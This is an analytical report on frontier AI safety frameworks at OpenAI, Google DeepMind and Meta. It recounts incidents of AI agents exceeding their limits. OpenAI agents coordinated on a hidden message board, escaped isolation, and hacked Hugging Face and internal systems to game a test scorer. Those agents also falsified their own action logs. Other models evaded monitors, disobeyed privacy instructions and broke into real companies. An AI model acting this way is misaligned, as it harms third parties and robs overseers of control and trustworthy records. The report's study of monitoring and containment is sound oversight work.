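Under the second criterion, a danger can stay off the main list because nobody yet knows how to test for it. OpenAI puts such dangers in "Research Categories" and promises to develop threat models and tests for them. They include long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction), deliberate underperformance in tests, self-replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological capabilities. Some of these bring extra requirements. For example, if a model reaches a threshold in a tracked category, OpenAI must also report on its safeguards against misalignment, which here means the model itself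 causing harm against its developer's intentions. Much of what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 fits the categories of long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards.

### What the High and Critical levels require

Each tracked category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and Critical if it opens a new route with no ready precedent.

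| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
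| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by a sustained fivefold speed-up over 2024 |

For a High model, OpenAI must secure the weights during development and have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys the model. If the model is High in cybersecurity, OpenAI also needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. For a Critical model, sufficient safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. OpenAI had not yet specified these safeguards when it wrote version 2, so in all three categories it must halt further development until it does.

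OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is far higher than Anthropic's, which is a doubling of the pace of progress. OpenAI's example is a fivefold acceleration, which must last several months. At that speed, a generation of progress, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, would take four weeks instead of 20 at the 2024 pace. The roughly twofold acceleration that METR found at Anthropic would therefore be too small to meet OpenAI's Critical level.

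To check whether a model has reached a threshold, staff first run automated tests with preset warning scores. They can add "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to find dangerous abilities. They test the model at full strength and treat the result as a lower bound on what attackers might achieve. A Capabilities Report presents the results, and a Safeguards Report describes the planned protections, the evidence that they work, and the remaining risk.

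### Who decides, and the clause about rivals

Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group judges the model's capability level and recommends whether to deploy, test further or add safeguards. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept the residual risk against the group's advice. That person also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. Management can also decide without the group's participation, and the framework says the group cannot "filibuster". Only the board can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports for that purpose.

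Under another clause, OpenAI may lower its requirements in the relevant area if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. That last condition is easy to meet if the competitor has almost no safeguards, so the main limit is OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk. Like any claim about marginal risk, that judgement depends on the baseline chosen. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its statements about Astra in August and September 2026.

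### The July break-in

According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, the trouble began during training runs in May, when agents started leaving notes for one another through an internal service that OpenAI provided for installing software. By late May they had used it to reach the internet. OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it in early July, but the agents soon found another way to communicate.

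On 8 July, OpenAI's agents set up a message board while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and it meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the outside world. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. The agents came from several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one that OpenAI describes as highly persistent.

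Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They looked for a general way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway, which led to the attack. In OpenAI's first account, described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They already had a way to produce the answers, but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had apparently never implemented that check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

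The investigators also found that the agents cooperated extensively. A few agents handed out assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their assignment. They also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained falsified entries, all on a small scale. Such entries could mislead any safeguard that relies on reading these records.

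OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents also got into a cluster of OpenAI's own computers and obtained credentials that exposed some internal data to the public internet. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. A day earlier, it had disclosed that it had pulled back another unreleased model over safety concerns, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. Among other things, that model had posted its test results online despite an instruction to keep them private.

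### How far METR could investigate

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to study the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at the company over three visits. OpenAI limited the study to the period from 26 June to 13 July, so it left out the earlier escape in May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's systems. The study also excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for fixing the problem. The company could remove non-public information from the published report, though the researchers stated that no removal was important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

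The Indian Express presents these terms as a sign that OpenAI tightly restricted its investigators. Wijk and colleagues describe a more cooperative company, saying it invited them back twice and supplied more data after they pointed out gaps. They stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other developers from inviting investigators influenced some of their drafting and redaction choices.

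The researchers also had about 1,300 very long transcripts, too many to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), they did not notice it lying in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught it. Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and often swayed by the agents' own reasoning. The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable because they come largely from the message board itself, but the explanations of motive depend more on the quality of the analysis. Nobody independent has examined why OpenAI missed the activity for two months, the question that matters most for judging its risk management.

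The investigators disagree with OpenAI mainly about how much time is left to respond, and less about the facts. Cotra wrote afterwards that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover and that there might be no further warning before it was too late. The Decoder reported that soon after OpenAI's disclosure in July, METR had called on developers to log such incidents and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, including into how training produced the behaviour. Such an investigation would cover much of what OpenAI left out of this one.

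### Astra reaches the Critical level

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Astra had played no part in the July attack. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and promised to let government agencies and selected safety organisations test it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) added that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber risk.

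So the framework affected an expensive project before anyone had proved the danger. It is less clear how strictly OpenAI followed it. For a Critical model, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified suitable safeguards, but the company continued the Astra work that met its new requirements. OpenAI could argue that it had specified the safeguards by setting those requirements. Outsiders have no Critical standard to check that argument against, because the published framework describes security controls only for the High level.

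On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed ones. While taking it, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led work, it also broke out of a well-defended browser to run commands on the host computer, and took full control of a well-defended operating system starting from an ordinary account.

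OpenAI nevertheless judged the remaining risk low enough for release. In a test of requests for forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, so the case for release depends heavily on OpenAI's other safeguards. The company added filters, stricter limits for risky accounts, and monitoring that can stop the model's own unauthorised actions. It also planned to open the most advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers.

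OpenAI also recreated the kind of opportunity that had led to the July attack by giving models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placing bait in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, took the bait in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but it mainly shows that the model does not repeat a known failure under test conditions. As with Anthropic's models, the result is weaker evidence if the model may have suspected it was being tested.

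OpenAI later released the model as GPT-6 Astra. The test scores it had published to support the Critical rating reflect special access for defensive security work, not the default product, so they do not measure the safeguards OpenAI relied on when it decided to release the model.

### The first pause and the new monitoring

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company immediately responded to the break-in by pausing models in its research clusters if they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful work) on its latest models intended for deployment. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, after introducing new security requirements.

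In the post, OpenAI also admitted that it had not monitored every run in which models used tools. It had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and the largest reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For Astra, the requirement covers all tool use.

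In the new system, detectors first inspect the model's internal activity for each small unit of text it produces. If they find something suspicious, other AI systems check the model's reasoning and actions for data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to get round safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system first flagging a concern. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use to produce their output.

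OpenAI replayed the July records through the new system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Even if staff had used their full 30 minutes to investigate, they would have had more than 29 hours left to stop the agents. But OpenAI designed the system after the incident, and a known attack is easier to recognise than a new one.

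### The September escape and the second pause

On 20 September, an agent in training was trying to identify the writer of a blog post. It was supposed to have no live internet access, but it found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

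The response was much slower. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run did not stop automatically as expected, and that staff were confused about whether it should have. They ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. It seems reasonable to count this as a likely breach of a critical boundary, in which case the August rule called for a pause about two hours earlier.

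OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested its systems further. The pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company also abandoned training of that model, even though the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour.

The run had a safety case, and OpenAI's explanation shows how such documents help and where they fall short. The safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. Because OpenAI had written both assumptions down, it could tell which one had failed and which other runs relied on it. But the safety case had not prevented the escape, and detection was of limited use without a reliable way to stop the agent.

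### Stopping a model, and moving it towards release

In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system, to deal with the second problem. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job receives an identification number, and that the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Within 35 seconds of a stop order, Control Room blocks the job from receiving any more output from the model. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests. Any research job that uses a model as an agent must also have an approved safety case.

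The 35 seconds start only when Control Room receives the order. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that someone or something must first detect the problem and decide to intervene. In September, almost all of the delay came at this earlier stage. Control Room removes one cause of that delay, because stopping a job no longer depends on the job's own software, but confusion about whether to stop a job could still delay a shutdown by hours. OpenAI has not published independent tests of Control Room or figures on how often it has used the system.

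OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) organises these measures into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next. During research, OpenAI is least sure how the model will behave, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and trains its frontier models without live internet access. Teams of its strongest models continually try to break out, which tests the isolation against attackers of similar ability. In internal deployment, employees can give a model access to the wider internet, company messages and code. Isolation then protects less, so OpenAI depends more on the model's alignment, system-level protections and monitoring.

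The company says these requirements slow its releases and that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. In its November post, it says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the reviewers' decisions and that the board's committee may oversee them.

### Why the framework missed the July danger

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had described the underlying problem eighteen months earlier. It argued that tests before release cannot catch a model that misbehaves during training or internal use, when it might sabotage research or copy its own weights out of the company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that the July attack was like a new aircraft crashing during a test flight onto people who were not even passengers.

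OpenAI's framework anticipated part of this. Its entry on High cyber capability warns that models able to get past isolation or monitoring could compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. But the required safeguards against misalignment applied to "large-scale internal deployment". The July test was large-scale, since OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, but the framework does not specify whether an evaluation counts as a deployment.

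The testing method made the omission worse. To learn what an attacker could achieve, staff following the framework remove a model's refusals and give it the best tools. The model in a cyber evaluation can therefore be more dangerous than any version customers will use. The framework uses evaluations to measure risk but sets no threshold for the risk of running them. A decision that a model is safe to release is little evidence that it is safe to test, because that decision assumes filters, refusals and account checks that staff may have switched off during the test. The model may also run close to the company's credentials and to the systems that train its successors.

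The framework's one strict rule for development, which covers models rated Critical, would not have helped in July either, because OpenAI had not rated any of the models involved that high. OpenAI paused some work after the break-in because of the incident itself, and it did the same in September. The rule led OpenAI to act only on Astra.

Based on later tests, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the July attack. If so, the company already had adequate protection and failed to use it in research. That is easier to fix than having no effective protection, but it makes the two months of unnoticed activity harder to excuse.

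Critics trace the problem to OpenAI's priorities. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee who now leads the AI Futures Project, complained to The Indian Express that a sandwich shop faces more safety rules than a company running thousands of agents. California, which sued OpenAI in November, has also accused it of putting growth ahead of safety. OpenAI says it is strengthening its safeguards and will slow down when they are not sufficient. The pauses support that claim, since they delayed its most valuable work. But the two clearest pauses followed failures, and a company with sound priorities might have extended its monitoring before the first failure.

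Outside evaluators may soon be able to judge this better. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning training run. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but finds that they fall short of the September pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators employee-level access. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say publicly how such removals affect what readers can judge.

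### The rewritten framework

In August OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new text by early December 2026. In May OpenAI (2026) had released a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new laws, but it kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

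In the 2025 version, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level before the update. OpenAI has promised that the revision will bring together its safeguards for training and deployment, and its posts since August already describe much stricter practices during training than the 2025 text requires. But without a revised framework, outsiders cannot tell which of these practices OpenAI has committed to keep, or what standard a Critical model's safeguards must meet.

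## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built its framework around early warning. It sets an alert threshold below each critical level of ability, which should give staff time to prepare safeguards. In cybersecurity, a Gemini model reached the alert threshold roughly eighteen months before Google said it could not rule out that a newer model was approaching the critical level. What happens after an alert depends almost entirely on Google's judgement, and the framework does not name the people who exercise it.

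### Critical and tracked levels

Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) presented the first version of Google DeepMind's framework in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. The current version of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, dates from 17 April 2026. Its main thresholds are critical capability levels. To set one, staff identify the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm and determine the minimum capabilities it would need to do so. Version 3.1 added tracked capability levels, which cover significant but less than severe harm.

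| Level | What the model can do | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons, critical | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, through chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks | 2+ |
| Weapons, tracked | Helps the same people enough to create a material risk of significant but not severe harm | None specified |
| Cyberattacks, critical | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
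| Manipulation, critical (exploratory) | Systematically changes people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Stealth and situational awareness, tracked | Understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that it might significantly undermine human control | None specified |
| Research acceleration, critical | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | 3 |
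| Research automation, critical | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | 4 |

The security numbers follow RAND's five-level scale. Google's "2+" is RAND's level 2 plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google accepts that states might want to steal a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks, but it argues that automated defences could limit the damage and that stronger security would hold back innovation too much.

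These levels are recommendations for the whole industry. Google can protect a model less than recommended if similar models elsewhere have weaker security, or if it decides that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. Like Anthropic, it argues that one company's precautions achieve little unless the others take them too.

Google DeepMind's threshold for research acceleration has no number, whereas Anthropic's is a doubling of the pace and OpenAI's example is a fivefold increase. A model also reaches DeepMind's threshold only after people have already used the model to speed up progress.

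Google has also reworked its approach to misalignment. Version 3.0 had an experimental critical level for models that could evade basic oversight, and a higher one for models that could undermine human control even while someone monitored their output. In version 3.1, Google turned the lower level into the tracked level for stealth, with almost the same wording, and dropped the higher one without replacing it. The tracked level leads to a formal risk review, which the experimental levels did not.

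### What Google reviews before release

When a model reaches a critical level, staff write a safety case, and "the appropriate governance function" must accept the remaining risk before release. A model at a tracked level needs a risk assessment but no safety case. For the research and stealth levels, the review also covers high-risk internal deployments, such as employees using a model to automate AI research or build security systems. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the extension of these reviews to large internal deployments with version 3.0.

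Google can continue developing a model without this review if the model weights are adequately secured, and it can meet that condition by judging its existing protection good enough. The framework has no equivalent of OpenAI's rule on halting development at the Critical level.

Staff may judge a model's misuse risk to be lower if a competitor's publicly available model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards. Unlike OpenAI, Google does not require itself to announce publicly when staff do this.

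The framework's single paragraph on governance mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews but no committee or officer, so it is much less specific than the rules at Anthropic or OpenAI. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the tracked levels and the stronger security standard, but calls the governance section thin and finds little external accountability.

### How the early warning works

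Google's full test of a model is called a critical capability assessment. It consists mainly of early warning evaluations, which test the abilities each threat model depends on.

The alert threshold is slightly below the critical level, and the margin has to cover any progress models could make before the next full assessment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the critical level is a test score of 80, models gain five points a month, and Google tests every three months. A model could gain 15 points between tests, so the alert should go off at 65. If progress then doubles to ten points a month, a model that scores 64 and raises no alert could reach 94 before the next test. Google would have to lower the alert to 50 or test every six weeks. The framework allows both kinds of adjustment but gives no figures for the margins.

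Google's testing schedule depends on events rather than fixed intervals. Google does a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, though it can skip this for a small release to trusted testers. After each later round of post-training (the stage that refines a model's skills and behaviour), staff check whether the new version is materially more capable. They repeat the full assessment only if it is and the change could undermine their reasons for accepting the risk. This makes more sense than following a calendar, but a new generation can improve so much that it passes the alert and critical levels at once. The first full assessment also has no fixed deadline before external release, and employees may have been using the model for some time by then.

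For AI research, Google may also rely on records of how much its models speed up its own work, because it does not expect any outsider to put significantly more effort into such research than it does. With weapons or cyberattacks, however, outsiders might try harder than the testers to draw out a model's abilities.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff and outside experts assess how close it is to the critical level and write a response plan. The alert itself does not delay a release. Most plans add safeguards, but if the experts conclude that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may move the alert threshold instead. Moving it is reasonable if the test turned out to be too easy, but a company that wants to release a model has a motive to reach that conclusion.

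### Gemini 3 Pro and the cyber alert

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows the method in use. To build its threat model for cyberattacks, Google studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years. Experts estimated what each phase had cost the attackers and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. From this, Google identified four key skills: gathering information about a target, building hacking tools, using them, and staying hidden.

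Google and an outside partner then wrote 50 challenges, 12 of them hard enough to challenge an experienced professional. Some involved writing an attack that uses a known software flaw. Gemini 3 Pro could run commands and search the web, and a challenge counted as solved if any of 75 attempts succeeded. This rule is generous, since a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would solve a challenge about 53% of the time. But it suits a test for rare abilities, because an attacker can also try many times.

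Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, compared with six for the Gemini 2.5 models. It solved two of the 11 through unintended shortcuts, but Google's experts counted them because they thought it could probably have solved them properly. The score put the model above the alert threshold.

Google had expected these challenges to become too easy and had commissioned 13 harder ones, each simulating a complete attack with several stages. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. Google's experts concluded that the model had not reached the critical level, and the company approved the release while keeping safeguards against cyber misuse.

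The decision looks reasonable on these results, but it relied on preliminary findings from a new test. Google did not publish the score that triggers the alert, or how many of the harder challenges a model must complete to reach the critical level. It also reported only complete attacks, so a model that failed at the last stage would score the same as one that failed at the first.

The biology results are harder to interpret. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the alert threshold for biology, and at first Google could not rule out that it had also reached the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than Deep Think on one set of biology questions and about the same on a test of virology troubleshooting, yet it did not reach the alert threshold. Google had changed its method in the meantime and says the new one reflects real-world harm more accurately. That may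 be right, but outsiders cannot check it without knowing the old and new thresholds.

Outside testers, whom Google did not name, also found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in limited circumstances. Google considered severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth or at understanding its situation, a reason that would not apply to a more capable model. Gemini 3 Pro had passed one of four challenges on stealth and three of eleven on situational awareness.

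### From the Gemini 2.5 dispute to Gemini 4

Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without a safety report. Critics said this broke commitments Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024.

Google published a short model card, its name for a system card, on 16 April. An AI governance expert called it meager, according to Fortune, and a Google spokesperson replied that a fuller report would come "once per model family". Google wrote in the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that this report would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available, and promised regular reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". Google removed that promise from the introduction when it updated the card on 9 May.

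In its reply, Google treated a preview as less than a release, but the public could already use the model. The missing information also mattered because Gemini 2.5 Pro turned out to be one of the first two models to reach the cyber alert threshold. The complaint was based on pledges Google had made outside the framework, and even version 3.1 of the framework does not require Google to publish a safety report on each model.

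Google now discloses far more. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers threat models, outside testing, resistance to attempts to defeat the safeguards, and signs that the model recognised when it was being tested. A long section on loss of control includes the assumptions behind Google's conclusions. Google also found that its models were automating some parts of AI research but had not significantly accelerated it overall. It introduced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, at first only to trusted cybersecurity defenders. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model* says the US government could test the model before its wider release.

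The main finding of the 217-page report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, is that Google could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was "approaching" the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons and the tracked level for stealth. The word "approaching" matters because the framework requires a safety case only when a model has reached a critical level. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google had promised to add safeguards whenever it could not rule out that a model was at a critical level.

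For Argon, Google could no longer rely on the argument it had made about Gemini 3 Pro's weakness at stealth. It built a system that monitors agents' reasoning and actions, with a dedicated response team. Google avoids training Argon directly against these monitors, because that could teach the model to hide its reasoning. According to Mowshowitz, Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, though it then performs worse on hard tasks.

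He also found the report frustrating because Google keeps the details of its safeguards vague and gives many scores without enough context to interpret them. In several places, Google compares Argon with whichever earlier model makes Argon look better. Google reported only that the red-teaming results for the model card met its launch requirements.

The newest model in the family, Gemini 4 Carbon, followed in late October. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) describes safeguards built on Argon's and a staged release that again began with cybersecurity defenders. Without safeguards, Carbon scored 54.8% on ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were taking when they attacked Hugging Face. Google also reported that alerts about serious misbehaviour during its staff's coding work had fallen by almost 80%. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now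 widely available around the world* reported the wider release in November. Google does not appear to have published a separate safety report for Carbon, which would fit its 2025 policy of one full report per model family. Without a separate report, outsiders cannot tell whether Carbon has reached a critical level that Argon may only have been approaching.

### Gemini enters three companies' systems

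In May 2026, the security firm Irregular was testing a Gemini model's hacking skills. It told the model to retrieve information from a fictional company, but a real company had the same name, and the test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. In one run, the model guessed passwords until it got into the real company's system. According to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*, in two other runs the model searched the web for the name, found other companies' login details in public repositories and used them.

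Irregular alerted Google only in late July, after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Irregular said the cause was the same issue that had affected other laboratories, and Business Standard's *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reports that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents linked to the firm. Several developers had therefore depended on the same contractor to keep their models isolated.

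Google disclosed the intrusions only when The Wall Street Journal asked about them in September. Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026) reports that Google had not disclosed them earlier because the model had done no damage and had stopped each time it identified the systems as real. Google compared the events to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find its security flaws. It had informed the three companies and the federal authorities, but would not identify the companies or the version of Gemini.

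Stopping was better than what OpenAI's agents did in July. But the bug bounty comparison is weak, because companies that run bounties invite people to test their systems, and these three companies had not. The model also stopped only after it had broken in. Critics called the intrusions a serious failure of containment, and that criticism is valid even if the model behaved as well as Google says.

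The framework would not have prevented this. It defines a low-risk external deployment as a small, private release to particular outside groups, which probably includes lending a model to a testing firm. Google can skip the full assessment for such a release because few people have access. In May, the danger came from the model's own actions, so having few users gave little protection.

The framework also did not require Google to tell the public. Google aims to inform governments when a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. It says only that it may consider sharing information with other organisations. Neither provision covers an intrusion by a model below the critical levels, even if other developers could learn much from it.

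## Developers that publish their model weights: Meta and Moonshot

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run their strongest models on computers they control, so they can still correct a mistake after release by tightening a filter, closing an account or withdrawing the model. A developer that publishes its weights gives up these options. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) points out that anyone with enough computing power can run, adapt and redistribute an open-weight model, and that nobody can recall it. The developer can't see who is using the copies, and a user can train a copy further until it stops refusing requests.

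Almost everything therefore depends on the decision to release, when the developer has to judge what other people could turn the model into, perhaps with tools that do not exist yet. After release, misuse is limited mainly by the model's abilities and the cost of running it. Cost is an obstacle for the largest models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, takes up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. A home computer cannot run it, but a well-funded group could rent machines that can.

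### Meta's 2025 test for release

Meta published its first framework in February 2025, when it was best known in AI for its open-weight Llama models. Meta started with catastrophic outcomes. For each one, staff wrote threat scenarios of how someone could cause it, then listed the abilities a model would have to supply. The current version still works this way. One of its outcomes is the spread of known chemical or biological weapons to people with low or moderate skill. In one scenario, a small group of such people succeeds at complex laboratory work, and the abilities they need from the model include graduate-level biology and chemistry and skill at explaining both to non-experts.

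Under the 2025 framework, Meta assessed whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. According to the framework text quoted by Wccftech, Meta first tested whether the model had all the abilities the scenario required, and investigated further only if it did. Meta would stop developing a model rated critical and would not release one rated high.

The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* objected that the meaning of "uniquely" was unclear and that Meta's framework covered only misuse by people. The word "uniquely" matters for open release. Read literally, it would let a developer justify releasing a dangerous model by pointing to another that is equally dangerous, since neither is the only one that makes the attack possible.

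### What Meta changed in 2026

Version 2, dated 7 April 2026, has a new name, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, and a change log that sets out the differences.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | Would the model uniquely enable a threat scenario? | Could the model substantially contribute to one? |
| Critical risk | Stop | Develop with mitigations |
| High risk | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
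| Moderate or lower risk | Release | Deploy |
| Main risk areas | Misuse | Misuse and loss of control |

A model now reaches the upper levels more easily because it only has to "substantially contribute" to an outcome, which means being a material factor in it. The older test required the model to uniquely enable the outcome, which means being "an essential controlling factor". If a group could make a toxin from textbooks in two years and a model cuts that to one, the model is a material factor but not an essential one. The older test still applies in one part of the critical level, which covers models that would uniquely enable an attack when no safeguard can contain the risk in the planned form of release.

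Reaching those levels has milder consequences, because Meta can proceed at every level if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower. The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides whether to approve a release, and Meta promises to publish a "preparedness report" on each one.

This arrangement suits a model that Meta hosts better than one whose weights it publishes. Meta says that before an open release, it will train the model on dangerous tasks to estimate its maximum capability, and will assume that attackers can retrain it. Meta rates a model's cybersecurity risk moderate or lower if the model solves fewer than 75% of simple hacking challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each challenge. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates the risk high and will not deploy the model until harder tests are complete. Breaking fully into a realistic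 company network without setting off any alarm is one result that would confirm the high rating.

These are demanding tests of ability, but the safeguards that Meta describes for biology are mainly refusals and systems that block dangerous answers. Meta's example of an acceptable result is a model that responds safely to at least 80% of the questions in a biological weapons test, and to 40% when the questioner uses typical tricks to get past the refusals. Even a hosted model with a 40% rate would depend heavily on its other defences. The figures mean little for an open-weight model, because a user can train the refusals away and run the model without the blocking system. Meta's own assumption about attackers implies that it should not rely on refusals to justify releasing the weights of a high-risk model, but the framework does not explicitly rule this out.

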